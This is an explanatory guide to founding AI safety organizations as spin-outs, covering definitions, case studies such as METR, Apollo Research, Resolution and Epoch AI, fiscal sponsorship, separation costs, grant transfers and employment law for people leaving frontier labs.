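# Spin-outs as a way of founding AI safety organizations

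## What counts as a spin-out, and the four routes

Many organizations that work on AI safety (research and policy to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm) began inside an older one. One chain starts at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, a researcher there, left and in April 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, for theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. Beth Barnes left OpenAI for ARC in 2022 and built a team there, ARC Evals, to test what AI models can do. On 19 September 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

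A spin-out is a new, legally separate organization whose founding team or core project comes from one identifiable earlier organization or cohort. The earlier organization is the parent, whether or not it agreed to the separation. A cohort is the people who go through one round of a fellowship or training programme. METR easily fits this definition because a working team left ARC with its project and formed its own legal entity. It is less clear whether ARC counts as a spin-out of OpenAI.

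Several other things look like spin-outs. A renamed organization is the same body with a new name, as with Resolution, an AI alignment research nonprofit that launched in 2026 as Sequent. In a merger, two organizations pool their staff and assets, and at least one stops existing as a separate organization. A project with a fiscal sponsor (a charity that holds its money and employs its staff) can have a name, a website and a director for years and still be legally part of the sponsor. Other new organizations are ordinary start-ups whose founders used to work elsewhere. Nearly every founder in the field did, so a definition that included these start-ups would include almost every organization.

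People in the field use "spin-out" more loosely. MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, calls the company Leap Laboratories "a spin out of MATS". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used similar words in 2026 to describe leaving its fiscal sponsor, which had housed the project but had not started it.

### A test, borrowed from labour economics

Economists who study new firms rely on payroll records, which don't show how a firm was founded, so they have had to pick thresholds. *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants* (Muendler, Rauch and Tocoian, 2012) uses Brazilian records that link formal employees to their employers to study firms that first appeared between 1995 and 2001. It applies two rules. Under the workforce rule, a new firm with five or more employees is an employee spinoff if at least 25 percent of them previously worked for the same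 existing firm. Under the manager rule, a new firm is an employee spinoff if its top-paid director (or top-paid manager, if it has no director) came from an existing firm in the same narrowly defined industry. About a third of new firms with five or more employees met the workforce rule, and about a sixth of new firms with salaried managers met the manager rule.

Muendler and colleagues chose one quarter as a reasonable cutoff because, in firms that pass the manager rule, the boss brings along on average 23 percent of the other staff from the old employer. That average describes what bosses typically do, and isn't evidence that know-how moves across at 25 percent but not at 20. Eriksson and Kuhn, who studied Danish firms of two to ten people, required one half, but noted that a 30 percent cutoff left their findings qualitatively the same. Fixing a cutoff in advance probably matters more than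 its exact value.

For AI safety organizations, the five-employee minimum is at least as useful as the percentage because they start so small. One person is a quarter of a four-person firm, but in a firm of five or more, reaching a quarter takes at least two people, the smallest number that could be called a team.

The Brazilian study also separates out divestitures, where the employer decides to set up a unit as a new firm. A new firm counts as a divestiture in the study if it has a suitable corporate form and takes at least 70 percent of the employees at one of the parent's plants. (This percentage is a share of the old workplace, while the one-quarter rule uses a share of the new firm.) METR resembles a divestiture more than a walkout, since a whole team left at the end of what it called an incubation period at ARC. Both kinds are spin-outs under the definition above, but only a divestiture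 needs the employer's agreement.

A workable test for an AI safety organization therefore has two questions:

- Did at least a quarter of the first staff, and at least two people, come from the same earlier organization or cohort?
- Did a project that was already running there, with its own results, data or grants, move across?

A legally separate body counts as a spin-out if the answer to either question is yes. The project question is needed because headcount can mislead. Muendler and colleagues conceded that a group of former colleagues with no manager among them may carry none of the know-how that matters. The headcount should use the staff list at launch, since later hiring dilutes every share. On this test, ARC looks like a start-up by a former OpenAI employee, unless one thinks Christiano's research programme was already an OpenAI project when he left. The manager rule would probably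 count it as a spin-out.

### Two hard cases

Resolution named seven founders at its launch. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Resolution is a spin-out with two parents because 43 percent of its founders came from AISI and 57 percent from Timaeus, and both shares exceed one quarter.

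With Eriksson and Kuhn's cutoff of one half, only Timaeus would count. The manager rule favors counting Resolution, because its research directors report to Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist. It seems wrong for one founder more or less to decide an organization's parentage, which is a reason to prefer the lower cutoff. The date of the count also matters, because Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and at 40 its seven founders would be less than a fifth of the organization.

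Resolution is also close to being a merger. Its founders wrote of the two groups "joining forces", and more researchers from both were to follow. If most of Timaeus ends up at Resolution, Timaeus will in effect have moved into a new organization, and "spin-out" will describe only the departures from AISI. Those look like a set of resignations. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving and said he would start a new nonprofit, but he did not describe a decision by the institute to release a team.

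Apollo Research is difficult to classify for a different reason. Judging by the founding lists, it was not a spin-out of Epoch, an organization that studies trends in AI. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was one of seven people on Epoch's founding team in 2022, but he was the only one of them among the eight starting members Apollo listed in 2023, which is well short of a quarter. No project moved from Epoch to Apollo either. Epoch gathered data and made forecasts, while Apollo set out to detect deception in AI models by testing their behaviour and studying their internal workings. This classification is fragile, because the share would reach a quarter if one other starting member had joined Epoch after its founding.

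The case for the fellowship is stronger, and Apollo narrowly counts as a cohort spin-out. Hobbhahn was in the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS, and Mikita Balesni, another of the eight, was also a MATS scholar. Together they make up exactly a quarter of the eight, counting the fellowship as a whole rather than a single cohort. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS uses that line in its recruiting material, so it should be discounted somewhat, but a founder is well placed to know how his own organization began.

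### The family tree

Some of these lines run through three generations. Each entry gives one link and its kind.

- **OpenAI to ARC (2021):** Christiano left and founded it; a former employee's start-up.
- **OpenAI to ARC Evals (2022):** Barnes moved to ARC and built the team there; a hosted project.
- **ARC to METR (2023):** the evaluations team left as a unit; a spin-out.
- **University of Oxford to GovAI (2021):** a research group on AI governance left the university's Future of Humanity Institute; a spin-out.
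- **OpenAI to AVERI (2026):** Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute for the auditing of frontier AI; a founder's former employer.
- **Epoch to Apollo Research (2023):** one shared founder; an earlier job.
- **MATS to Apollo Research (2023):** at least two of eight starting members; a cohort spin-out, narrowly.
- **MATS to Timaeus (2023):** Hoogland was in the same cohort as Hobbhahn; a cohort link.
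- **MATS to Leap Laboratories:** a spin-out in MATS's own description.
- **AISI to Resolution (2026):** three of seven founders; a spin-out.
- **Timaeus to Resolution (2026):** four of seven founders; a spin-out, possibly on the way to a merger.
- **Rethink Priorities to Epoch (2022) and to Apollo Research (2023):** fiscal sponsorship; a legal home and no more.

### The legal and funding terms

A new team often has the promise of a grant before it has a bank account. It can use a **fiscal sponsor**, an existing charity that receives grants, employs staff and carries legal responsibility for a project that is not yet its own charity, usually in exchange for a percentage of the money. The sponsor signs the contracts, and the project's director runs the work but cannot make legally binding commitments. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, sponsored Apollo in this way. Apollo's founders expected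 to leave the sponsorship after 6 to 12 months, but it took them more than two years.

**501(c)(3)**, named after a section of the tax code, is the United States tax status of charities such as METR. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and most foundations find it much easier to give to an organization with this status. In exchange, nobody may own its profits, and its assets must stay in charitable use.

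A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares. Apollo took this form in January 2026, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its tests. A charity cannot simply give its assets to a company with investors, so Apollo Research (2026) hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then paid the nonprofit entity that amount.

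A **restricted grant** is money that a donor gives for a stated purpose, and it can be moved to another organization or use only as the grant's terms allow. Suppose a foundation gives a host $500,000 for evaluations work, and the evaluations team leaves when half of it is unspent. The host must go back to the foundation before it can send the balance to the team's new organization or spend it on something else.

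### The four routes

The table gives the usual position in the United States and Britain, but a contract can change almost any entry. The separation agreement in the first row is the contract that settles which money, staff, contracts, data, code and names pass from parent to spin-out. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

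| Route | Who must consent | Who owns the work | Who pays in the first months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted nonprofit team (METR) | The host's board, and the funder of any restricted grant that is to move | The host, until a separation agreement passes it on | The host, from the project's own grants, and then new donors |
| Frontier-lab team | Nobody, for people who resign; the company, for anything they want to take | The company, including code, data, models and unpublished results | Donors, investors or the founders' savings |
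| University or government group (GovAI, Resolution) | Nobody, for people who resign; the institution, for grants, contracts, data or its name | Mostly the institution, though academics often keep the rights in their papers | A new grant, sometimes with part-time pay from the old employer |
| Fellowship cohort (Apollo, Timaeus) | Usually nobody beyond mentors and co-authors | Usually the fellows and their co-authors, subject to the fellowship's terms | The stipend while it lasts, and then a start-up grant, often through a fiscal sponsor |

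Founders can resign from any of these places, but the routes differ in how much they need to take with them. A hosted team that wants to keep its data, grants and running contracts has to negotiate, whereas a few fellows with an idea mostly don't, though they start with much less. One organization can face both situations in turn, as Apollo did when it came out of a cohort in 2023 and had to arrange a hosted project's exit in 2026.

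### One large funder

Coefficient Giving provided early money on several of these routes. This grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022. It backed Apollo in June 2023 and later recommended another $2,178,700, as it recorded in *Apollo Research — General Support*. On the fellowship route, it funds the MATS programme itself, which Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, describes as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" in an appeal for further donations.

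Coefficient Giving's largest grant to any of these organizations went to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring success and on how much computing power the work needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Resolution had said at launch that it hoped to raise $100–150 million initially, so the base alone met that goal. Coefficient Giving is its only funder to start with.

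This concentration of funding makes a spin-out fast when the funder already knows the people, but it also makes a refusal hard to get around. A parent and its spin-out may also apply to the same funder. Kidd complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that grantmakers had "throttled the growth of nascent orgs", sometimes on purpose. He runs an organization that wants to grow, and he admitted that his post was less well substantiated than he would like. One commenter replied that founders' own judgement matters more in AI safety than in business because market forces don't help the field. If that is right, a large funder's choice of founders partly replaces the selection that customers make elsewhere, and a mistake can last longer.

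An organization can raise large sums from sources other than Coefficient Giving, as METR has. The donors METR names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but not Coefficient Giving. METR announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through the Audacious Project, in October 2024, ten months after it left ARC.

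## Separating a hosted team from its parent nonprofit

A hosted team's host is its legal home. The host may be the parent where the project began, as ARC was for METR, or a fiscal sponsor that took in an existing team, as Rethink Priorities did with Epoch. The steps for leaving are much the same in both cases.

### Stay, move or incorporate

A team that has outgrown its arrangement can stay anyway, move to another fiscal sponsor, or form its own charity.

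The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has stayed with Rethink Priorities. According to IAPS, the host's operations department meets its needs, and IAPS is accountable to the host's board. Its researchers don't have to find a bookkeeper, an insurer or a set of directors. The drawback, apart from any fee, is that the host's board has other projects to look after and could legally overrule the team, though a good host will respect intellectual independence, which IAPS counts among its core values.

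Moving to another sponsor suits a team whose work no longer fits its host but that isn't ready to run a charity. The team still has to transfer its grants, employment contracts and accounts, and avoids only forming a new entity and waiting for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to approve its tax-exempt status. If it incorporates later, it will have to transfer everything again.

Incorporating separately makes most sense when the host would not have chosen to do the team's work itself or would rather not be liable for it. ARC was set up for theoretical research, and a theory group has little reason of its own to take on the security and insurance obligations that come with testing unreleased AI models.

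Whether a team should separate from its host depends largely on what kind of host it is. Hive, a small nonprofit for animal advocates, at first leaned toward keeping a project called Sentient Futures as a long-term programme. Balderson (2026), in *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, reports that experienced operations staff repeatedly advised against it because long-term sponsorship is a heavier burden than a small charity expects and leaves lasting doubt about who owns and is responsible for what. Balderson aims her advice at hosts for whom sponsorship is a sideline. It applies less to Rethink Priorities, which has had several projects under one operations department, although Epoch and Apollo both eventually left.

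### What independence costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team spends $3 million a year and its sponsor takes 8 percent, or $240,000. On its own, the team would spend $235,000 on the same functions: $150,000 for an operations lead, including benefits and payroll taxes, $40,000 for bookkeeping, $25,000 for an audit and $20,000 for insurance. The two options would cost the same at a budget of about $2.9 million.

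The result moves a lot with the assumptions. The last column adds a second operations hire at $120,000.

| Sponsor's fee | Break-even budget, one operations hire | Break-even budget, two operations hires |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 8% | $2.9 million | $4.4 million |
| 10% | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |

Separation also has a one-off cost in legal fees and staff time. The team with a $3 million budget saves $5,000 a year by leaving, so if separation costs $100,000, it needs 20 years to recover the money. With a $5 million budget and the same overhead, it saves $165,000 a year and recovers the money in a little over seven months.

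However, overhead rises as a team grows. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* puts 84 percent of that under programmes, which leaves about $1.3 million for everything else. An 8 percent fee on the same spending would have been about $660,000. This comparison overstates the extra cost of independence, because the $1.3 million includes management and fundraising that a hosted project also has to pay for. But it suggests that a single operations hire is not enough for long. METR's website now lists seven operations staff and 25 technical staff. METR's job advertisement *Head of Operations* suggests that the operations staff handle payroll, accounting, financial audits, legal compliance, IT and risk management.

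Saving money is therefore a poor reason for a team near the break-even point to leave. The arithmetic is more useful for checking whether a team that wants to leave for other reasons can afford to.

### Sentient Futures and the advice to leave sooner

Sentient Futures, which works on what AI will mean for animals and other sentient beings, began inside Hive under the name AI for Animals. It became an independent legal entity in 2025, about a year and a half after it started. The separation took around nine months from the decision to full independence. If the year and a half includes those nine months, the team spent roughly half its time at Hive separating from it.

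Balderson thinks that three to five months would often be enough and that Hive went slowly to spare the new team stress. Her main advice is to start separating as soon as the project's focus clearly differs from the parent's, and she says that if people are already debating whether it's time, it probably is. A growing project keeps adding files, accounts, subscriptions and contacts to the parent's systems, and someone will have to separate them later.

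That last rule seems too strong. Teams debate leaving when something about the host annoys them, and many of those debates should end with a better agreement with it. Balderson also describes one separation that went well, from the parent's side. Hive found it easier to focus on its own mission afterwards, while much of the operational work fell on the Sentient Futures team. (Constance Li, who runs Sentient Futures, commented on the draft, so Balderson probably doesn't misrepresent her side.) The three to five months is an estimate, and such estimates tend to be too short, as Apollo's was.

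The arithmetic above also makes the advice hard to follow. A team with a budget of $500,000 would pay a sponsor $40,000 at 8 percent, which wouldn't buy much of an operations department. Balderson recommends an order of separation that gets around this. A project first separates its public identity, then its website and community spaces, then its finances and internal tools, and applies for its own legal status only when it is confident that the separation is real. A young team can do the early parts in its first months at almost no cost, setting up its own name, file storage and mailing list while the host still runs payroll. This avoids most of the entanglement that would complicate a later exit, and very little is lost if the team stays.

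### Agreement, entity and tax status

The table sets out the whole procedure. The times for accounts, announcement and clean-up follow Balderson's timeline, and the others are rough estimates.

| Step | What it depends on | How long it takes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the split with the host's board | A settled view among the leaders on both sides | About a month, after what may be a long hesitation | Funders or staff hear of the plan before the board has voted |
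| Form the entity and its board | A lawyer, a name, and directors willing to serve | Weeks | Nobody on the new board can negotiate with the host |
| Apply for tax status and bridge the wait | The entity's papers and a credible budget | Months, outside the team's control | A donor is ready to pay and the team has no way to take the money |
| Write the separation agreement | A complete list of money, people, contracts and property | One to two months | The two sides argue about an item after it has moved |
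| Move grants, staff and property | Consent from funders, contract partners and employees | Two to four months | A missed payroll, a lapsed visa, a lost password |
| Announce the new name | Working accounts under that name | One to two months | Funders ask whether the two are the same organization |
| End shared services | Replacements that already work | One to two months, longer by agreement | The host's staff still do the new team's administration |

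The host's board has to vote because the host is giving away charitable property. The directors owe their duty to the host, so they need a reason why the transfer serves the host's own purposes, usually that the work will continue in an organization better suited to it. A useful resolution includes a target date, the expected amount, who may approve details, and what will happen if the application for tax-exempt status fails.

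Hive found the vote and the paperwork easier than making the decision and having the conversation. Balderson recommends opening with the shared wish that both organizations do well, stating the decision plainly, and moving straight to a timeline. The two teams then worked from one transition plan that gave every task an owner and a deadline, with an operations professional on each side. Balderson's advice is good for a host that has already decided. A team that wants to leave a reluctant host can't announce a decision that the host's board has yet to make, so it will do better to arrive with a draft plan that includes what the host keeps.

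Registering a nonprofit corporation is quick, but finding directors can take longer, and founders in a hurry may appoint each other. Since the new board's first real task is to agree terms with the host, at least some of its members should not work for either organization. Balderson suggests starting at the beginning of the year, because a US charity files a return for each tax year in which it exists, and one that forms in November may have to file a return for two months of almost no activity.

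The new corporation then applies to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status. Approval is normally retroactive to the date of incorporation if the corporation applies within 27 months of that date, but many foundations won't pay until they see the IRS approval letter. Hive supported Sentient Futures in the meantime by changing the form of its sponsorship. At first Sentient Futures was legally part of Hive. Once it had its own legal entity, Hive received donations for it and passed them on as grants. Under this arrangement the host is still responsible for ensuring that the money goes to charitable work, so it needs a grant agreement and reports, but the new team can already run its own bank account and payroll.

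The wait for IRS approval can change a team's plans. Luthien, a small AI safety start-up that began as a nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation in early 2026. It listed the delay among its reasons, although the start-up programme it had joined required a for-profit company anyway. Balderson found that, after approval, the IRS can take another one to two months to add a charity to its public register, which software companies check before granting nonprofit discounts.

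### Moving money, people and property

The host and the team should sign a separation agreement before anything of value moves. It should list everything being transferred and specify who pays a bill that arrives after the split, who is responsible for a mistake in work done before it, who may publish unfinished research, and when each shared service ends. Transferring intellectual property between two charities is usually simple, because the host can grant the code and data to the new organization for the same charitable purpose. A transfer to a company is harder, as Apollo's payment to its own nonprofit showed. Luthien avoided the problem because its founders had signed agreements that assigned their inventions directly to the new company, so the nonprofit had nothing to transfer. A hosted team can rarely do this, since the host employed the people who wrote the code.

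Restricted grants need the most care. Around 2023, while ARC still housed the evaluations team, it received grants for different purposes. According to Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, Founders Pledge gave $1,846,000 for "General Support of Arc Evals Team". Any of that money left at the separation should go with the team, because ARC could no longer use it for the stated purpose. Effective Ventures Foundation USA gave $1.5 million for general support of the nonprofit, which ARC's board could keep or share as it liked. Good Ventures Foundation gave $1.25 million for research related to AI alignment. That covers ARC's theoretical work but may not cover tests of what models can do, so someone would have to ask the funder. These descriptions are only short labels from tax data, and the grant letters would show what each grant allows.

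For each grant, the host and the team should write down the unspent balance, the stated purpose, the end date and any reports still due, then ask the funder what to do with the balance. The funder may let the host transfer it, ask for it back and issue a new grant, or tell the host to keep the money and finish the work. This can take a while, and there is no standard answer. Luthien wrote to everyone who had supported its nonprofit and dealt with them case by case. Apollo says it began telling funders in 2023 that it might become a company, more than two years before it did. A hosted team can give similar notice with one sentence in each grant application, saying that it may become independent and would like the balance to move with it.

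Nobody can calculate the final transfer until the last invoices and salaries have gone through the host's books. Balderson therefore advises opening the new bank account early. The host can also send most of the money at once and hold back a reserve for late bills.

Transferring contracts may also require consent. In 2023 ARC's evaluation project tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. If an agreement for such access names the host as the party, the new organization can't assume it is covered, even if everyone who does the work has moved. It needs the AI company's written consent or a new contract, and confidential material should stay with the host until it has one or the other.

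Employees have to accept new jobs, ideally with the old contract ending one day and the new one starting the next. Before the new contracts start, the new employer needs to arrange a payroll provider and health insurance and decide how to handle accrued holiday. Visas can delay the whole move. If a worker is on an employer-sponsored visa such as the H-1B, the new employer generally has to file its own petition, and it may not be able to do so until it has a tax number, a bank account and an office. An immigration lawyer should review each case before anyone sets the date of the move, and a person whose papers aren't ready may have to stay with the host longer.

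Code and datasets are easy to copy, so the agreement mainly has to settle who may license and publish them. Office accounts cause more trouble than one might expect. Sentient Futures had to leave Hive's shared file storage, task tracker, password manager and contact database. The checklist in Balderson even covers video channels, where the new owner may have to download every recording and upload it again. Her default was to separate every account unless both sides could easily keep a copy. It helps to find out whose card pays for each subscription, since an account can disappear when the host cancels the card.

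### Names and shared services

The team should settle on its new name early, even if it announces it later, because the name goes on the incorporation papers, the tax application and the bank account. The team has to change its existing name if that name includes the parent's, as ARC Evals did. Otherwise it can keep the name, though AI for Animals changed its name too.

People keep confusing the two organizations after the split is announced. Some funders weren't sure whether Hive and Sentient Futures were one organization, which complicated partnerships and grants. Hive had contributed to this before the decision by advertising jobs at Sentient Futures in its own style, with the words "come work with us". Many people also recognized the founders and assumed they still ran Hive. Balderson's remedies are small: staff wore the right organization's shirt at conferences, leaders listed their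 new role first on LinkedIn, and Sentient Futures moved the mention of Hive out of the first sentence about itself. Until the tax status is final, the website should name the fiscal sponsor so that donors know whose charity they are giving to.

Shared services end last, and a few may never end. Li stayed on Hive's board, and her team can still ask Hive's staff questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that began as a project of the Swiss charity Effective Altruism Foundation, moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The center says the Swiss foundation continued to support it afterwards, including by collecting donations on its behalf. Donors often get tax relief only on gifts to a charity in their own country, so an arrangement like this can be worth keeping for years. It needs a written agreement with a named person on each side. Services that continue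 without anyone having chosen to keep them are the ones to worry about, such as a former colleague's access to the parent's passwords, or help from the parent's bookkeeper that nobody pays for.

### METR

METR took its new name in December 2023, before it was legally separate from ARC. GiveRadar, which draws on IRS data, lists 2024 as the year METR was founded and the year gifts to it became tax-deductible. A copy of METR's home page, apparently from February 2024, still includes the words "we are spinning out". The advisers listed there are Christiano, then ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, a former ARC officer.

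As METR's host, ARC accepted donations for it in the meantime. METR's review of its first year, published that February, directed donors to a fundraising page in ARC's name, as the excerpt at PulseAugur shows. The page, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, raised $20,544 from 20 supporters under ARC's tax number. This was tiny next to METR's budget, but the method would have worked for a larger gift.

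METR's tax return for 2024 allows an estimate of when the staff moved. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists eleven paid officers and key employees, six of whom were also paid that year by a "related" organization. Barnes and three of her colleagues received 30 to 33 percent of their total pay for the year from that organization. If it was ARC, and if salaries stayed level, METR took over their pay between mid-April and the start of May 2024, about seven months after the team announced that it would leave ARC. Kyle Scott, who had been ARC's treasurer, became METR's secretary and treasurer.

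The parent, ARC, also reported a grant to METR for the stated purpose of "program spin-off". Siviq, a database of company and charity records, gives the amount as $4,477,169, while Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* gives $4,553,935. Neither explains the $76,766 difference. US charities report cash and donated property in separate columns, so one figure may include equipment that the other leaves out. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that is probably the year ARC filed the return, and 2024 fits the rest of the record better.

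The grant of about $4.5 million was large for both organizations. It equalled some 60 percent of ARC's assets at the end of 2023, although part of it may have been new money that donors gave ARC for METR. In 2024 METR took in $13.6 million, spent $8.2 million and finished with net assets of $5.4 million, which equalled its surplus, so it had started the year with none. That reserve covered almost eight months of spending. If METR booked the grant that year, it would otherwise have had less than $1 million, or about six weeks of spending. A board negotiating a separation could reasonably ask for similar support, since a new charity has no savings and its first large grant may come late, as METR's did in October 2024.

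On 26 April 2024, during the weeks when payroll seems to have moved, METR's president, Emma Abele, became executive director and Barnes became head of research. According to METR, Abele had joined in March 2023 as chief of staff and helped to form the independent nonprofit. The arrangement was short-lived, though it makes sense to let a founder do research while someone else builds the organization. METR's *Emma Abele* says she has been on leave since February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member, and METR's *Beth Barnes* again describes the founder as chief executive. A team that relies on one colleague to handle its separation should make sure a second person knows where everything is.

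METR is now funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract from the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it uses the companies' models extensively for free. Its president, Chris Painter, was also paid partly by the related organization in 2024. In September 2026, Painter submitted testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. The evaluations team's former web address, on ARC's domain, shows METR's current posts, so links from 2023 still work.

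### Epoch AI

Epoch AI separated from Rethink Priorities, a host that had not founded it. *Making sense of AI* recounts that Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models. It became an organization in 2022, with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch's impact report for 2025 says it "spun out from its fiscal sponsor" early that year and began operating as an independent 501(c)(3) (Epoch AI, 2026). Although Rethink Priorities was only its legal home, leaving still meant moving money, contracts and staff.

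Epoch had been under sponsorship for roughly two and a half years. It spent $5 million in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before, so it must have spent about $2.9 million in 2024, its last full year with the sponsor. That happens to be the break-even point in the invented example. At the 2025 level, an 8 percent fee would have come to $400,000. By then Epoch had 21 full-time staff, and that year it had thirteen commissioned projects and consultations, with clients that included Google DeepMind and xAI. A host would have had to sign and take responsibility for each of those contracts.

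The timing may also have made the grants easier to move. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists large grants from Coefficient Giving in April 2023 and April 2024, and the next, of $8.5 million, in April 2025. A team that leaves shortly before a renewal has less of its previous grant left to transfer, and the funder can make the new grant directly to the new charity. Epoch hasn't given this as its reason for the timing, but any hosted team with a yearly grant could plan its exit around the renewal date.

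Epoch got its own board when it became independent. In January 2026 the members were Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Maria de la Lama. Sevilla published a mission statement for Epoch in June 2025, and the organization now publishes details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Outsiders who object to a hosted team's choice of clients can complain to the host's board. After the separation, the team's own directors have to answer such complaints, and they can refer to published rules when they do.

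## Leaving a frontier lab to found a safety organization

People who leave a frontier lab normally just resign, whereas a hosted team leaves with its host's consent and usually its help. The former employees' new organization may then criticize the lab or test its products. The lab and the new organization seldom have a separation agreement, so the founders' freedom depends on the contracts they signed when they joined the lab and on anything they sign when they leave.

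### Four foundings

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He left at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC on 26 April. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), Christiano made no complaint about OpenAI and wrote that he would work on theory, alone at first, and hoped that leading labs would adopt the results. ARC's early funding included the Open Philanthropy grant and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, ARC promised to return the foundation's money.

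Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. Several senior colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Chris Olah. In 2021 they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, and that May they announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Amodei has since said that the group believed larger models would keep getting better and that safety work had to grow alongside them. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is less productive than pursuing your own. Anthropic easily meets the headcount test for a spin-out. It is also a frontier lab, and people in the field still dispute whether founding it sped up competition.

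Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. That goal is about $464,000 per person per year, including all costs, so $7.5 million would support a full staff for just under 14 months. The funders include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer.

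Sampura Research, a nonprofit started by former Google researchers, became public in August 2026. Rishub Jain had joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023. The next year, he and his colleagues found that people and AI together were only modestly better than AI alone at spotting weaknesses in AI systems, and some of the team lost interest. Jain left the team but continued the work in his own time. He left the company in May 2026, expecting to become an independent researcher. When he asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant for research expenses, the funder encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. He and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, have raised $6.5 million and have pledges for another $4.2 million. They plan to build a "judge", part human and part AI, that checks models for unsafe behaviour.

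### Deciding what needs to happen outside

A founder should first ask whether the work would be worth less if a lab employee did it. Brundage thought his would be. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent that he couldn't publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. His last reason for leaving was that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company should do.

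Fortune (2024) compared his complaint about publishing to an episode from the year before, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company.

The work may also need something that only the lab has. Someone who studies how a model changes during training needs the unfinished model, and no outside organization can count on getting it. Writing rules for auditing requires much less access. Brundage thought that working outside a lab suits policy research more often than safety and security work, and he told most people who asked that they should consider working at OpenAI. He expected to lose some information about the newest systems but thought that enough was public. He wrote that in 2024, when he saw little difference between the models inside labs and those on sale. A founder today would have to check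 whether that is still true.

Leaving also affects the work left behind at the lab. OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left, news that Obsolete's *End of an Era* described as buried in the tweet announcing his departure. The team's economists went to the company's new chief economist, and the others went to various teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards and told colleagues she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of policy research. A team lead who can do useful work in either place should consider that loss when deciding whether to leave, though OpenAI might have broken up Brundage's team anyway.

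### Employment contracts in California and England

Most frontier-lab staff work in California, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The laws of the two places differ most on **non-competes**, clauses that stop a former employee from working for or founding a competitor. An **invention assignment** gives the employer whatever the employee invents, a **non-solicitation clause** stops a former employee from recruiting colleagues or approaching clients, and confidentiality terms protect the company's secrets.

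| Question | California | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns work done for the lab? | The lab, under the invention assignment | The lab, by statute, for most inventions and writing that are part of the job |
| Who owns an evening project? | The employee, if it used no company time, equipment or secrets and has nothing to do with the lab's business or planned research | Usually the employee, if it falls outside their duties |
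| Can the lab stop a leaver from competing? | No | Yes, for a limited time, if the clause is reasonable |
| Can the lab stop a leaver from recruiting colleagues? | Usually not, once the person has left | Often, for six to twelve months, if the colleagues are senior or worked closely with the leaver |
| Can a leaver use the lab's secrets? | No | No |

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes non-compete agreements void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, California has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce void non-competes, even if the employee signed in another state. A federal court blocked the Federal Trade Commission's national ban in August 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so whether a non-compete binds a lab employee elsewhere depends on that state's law.

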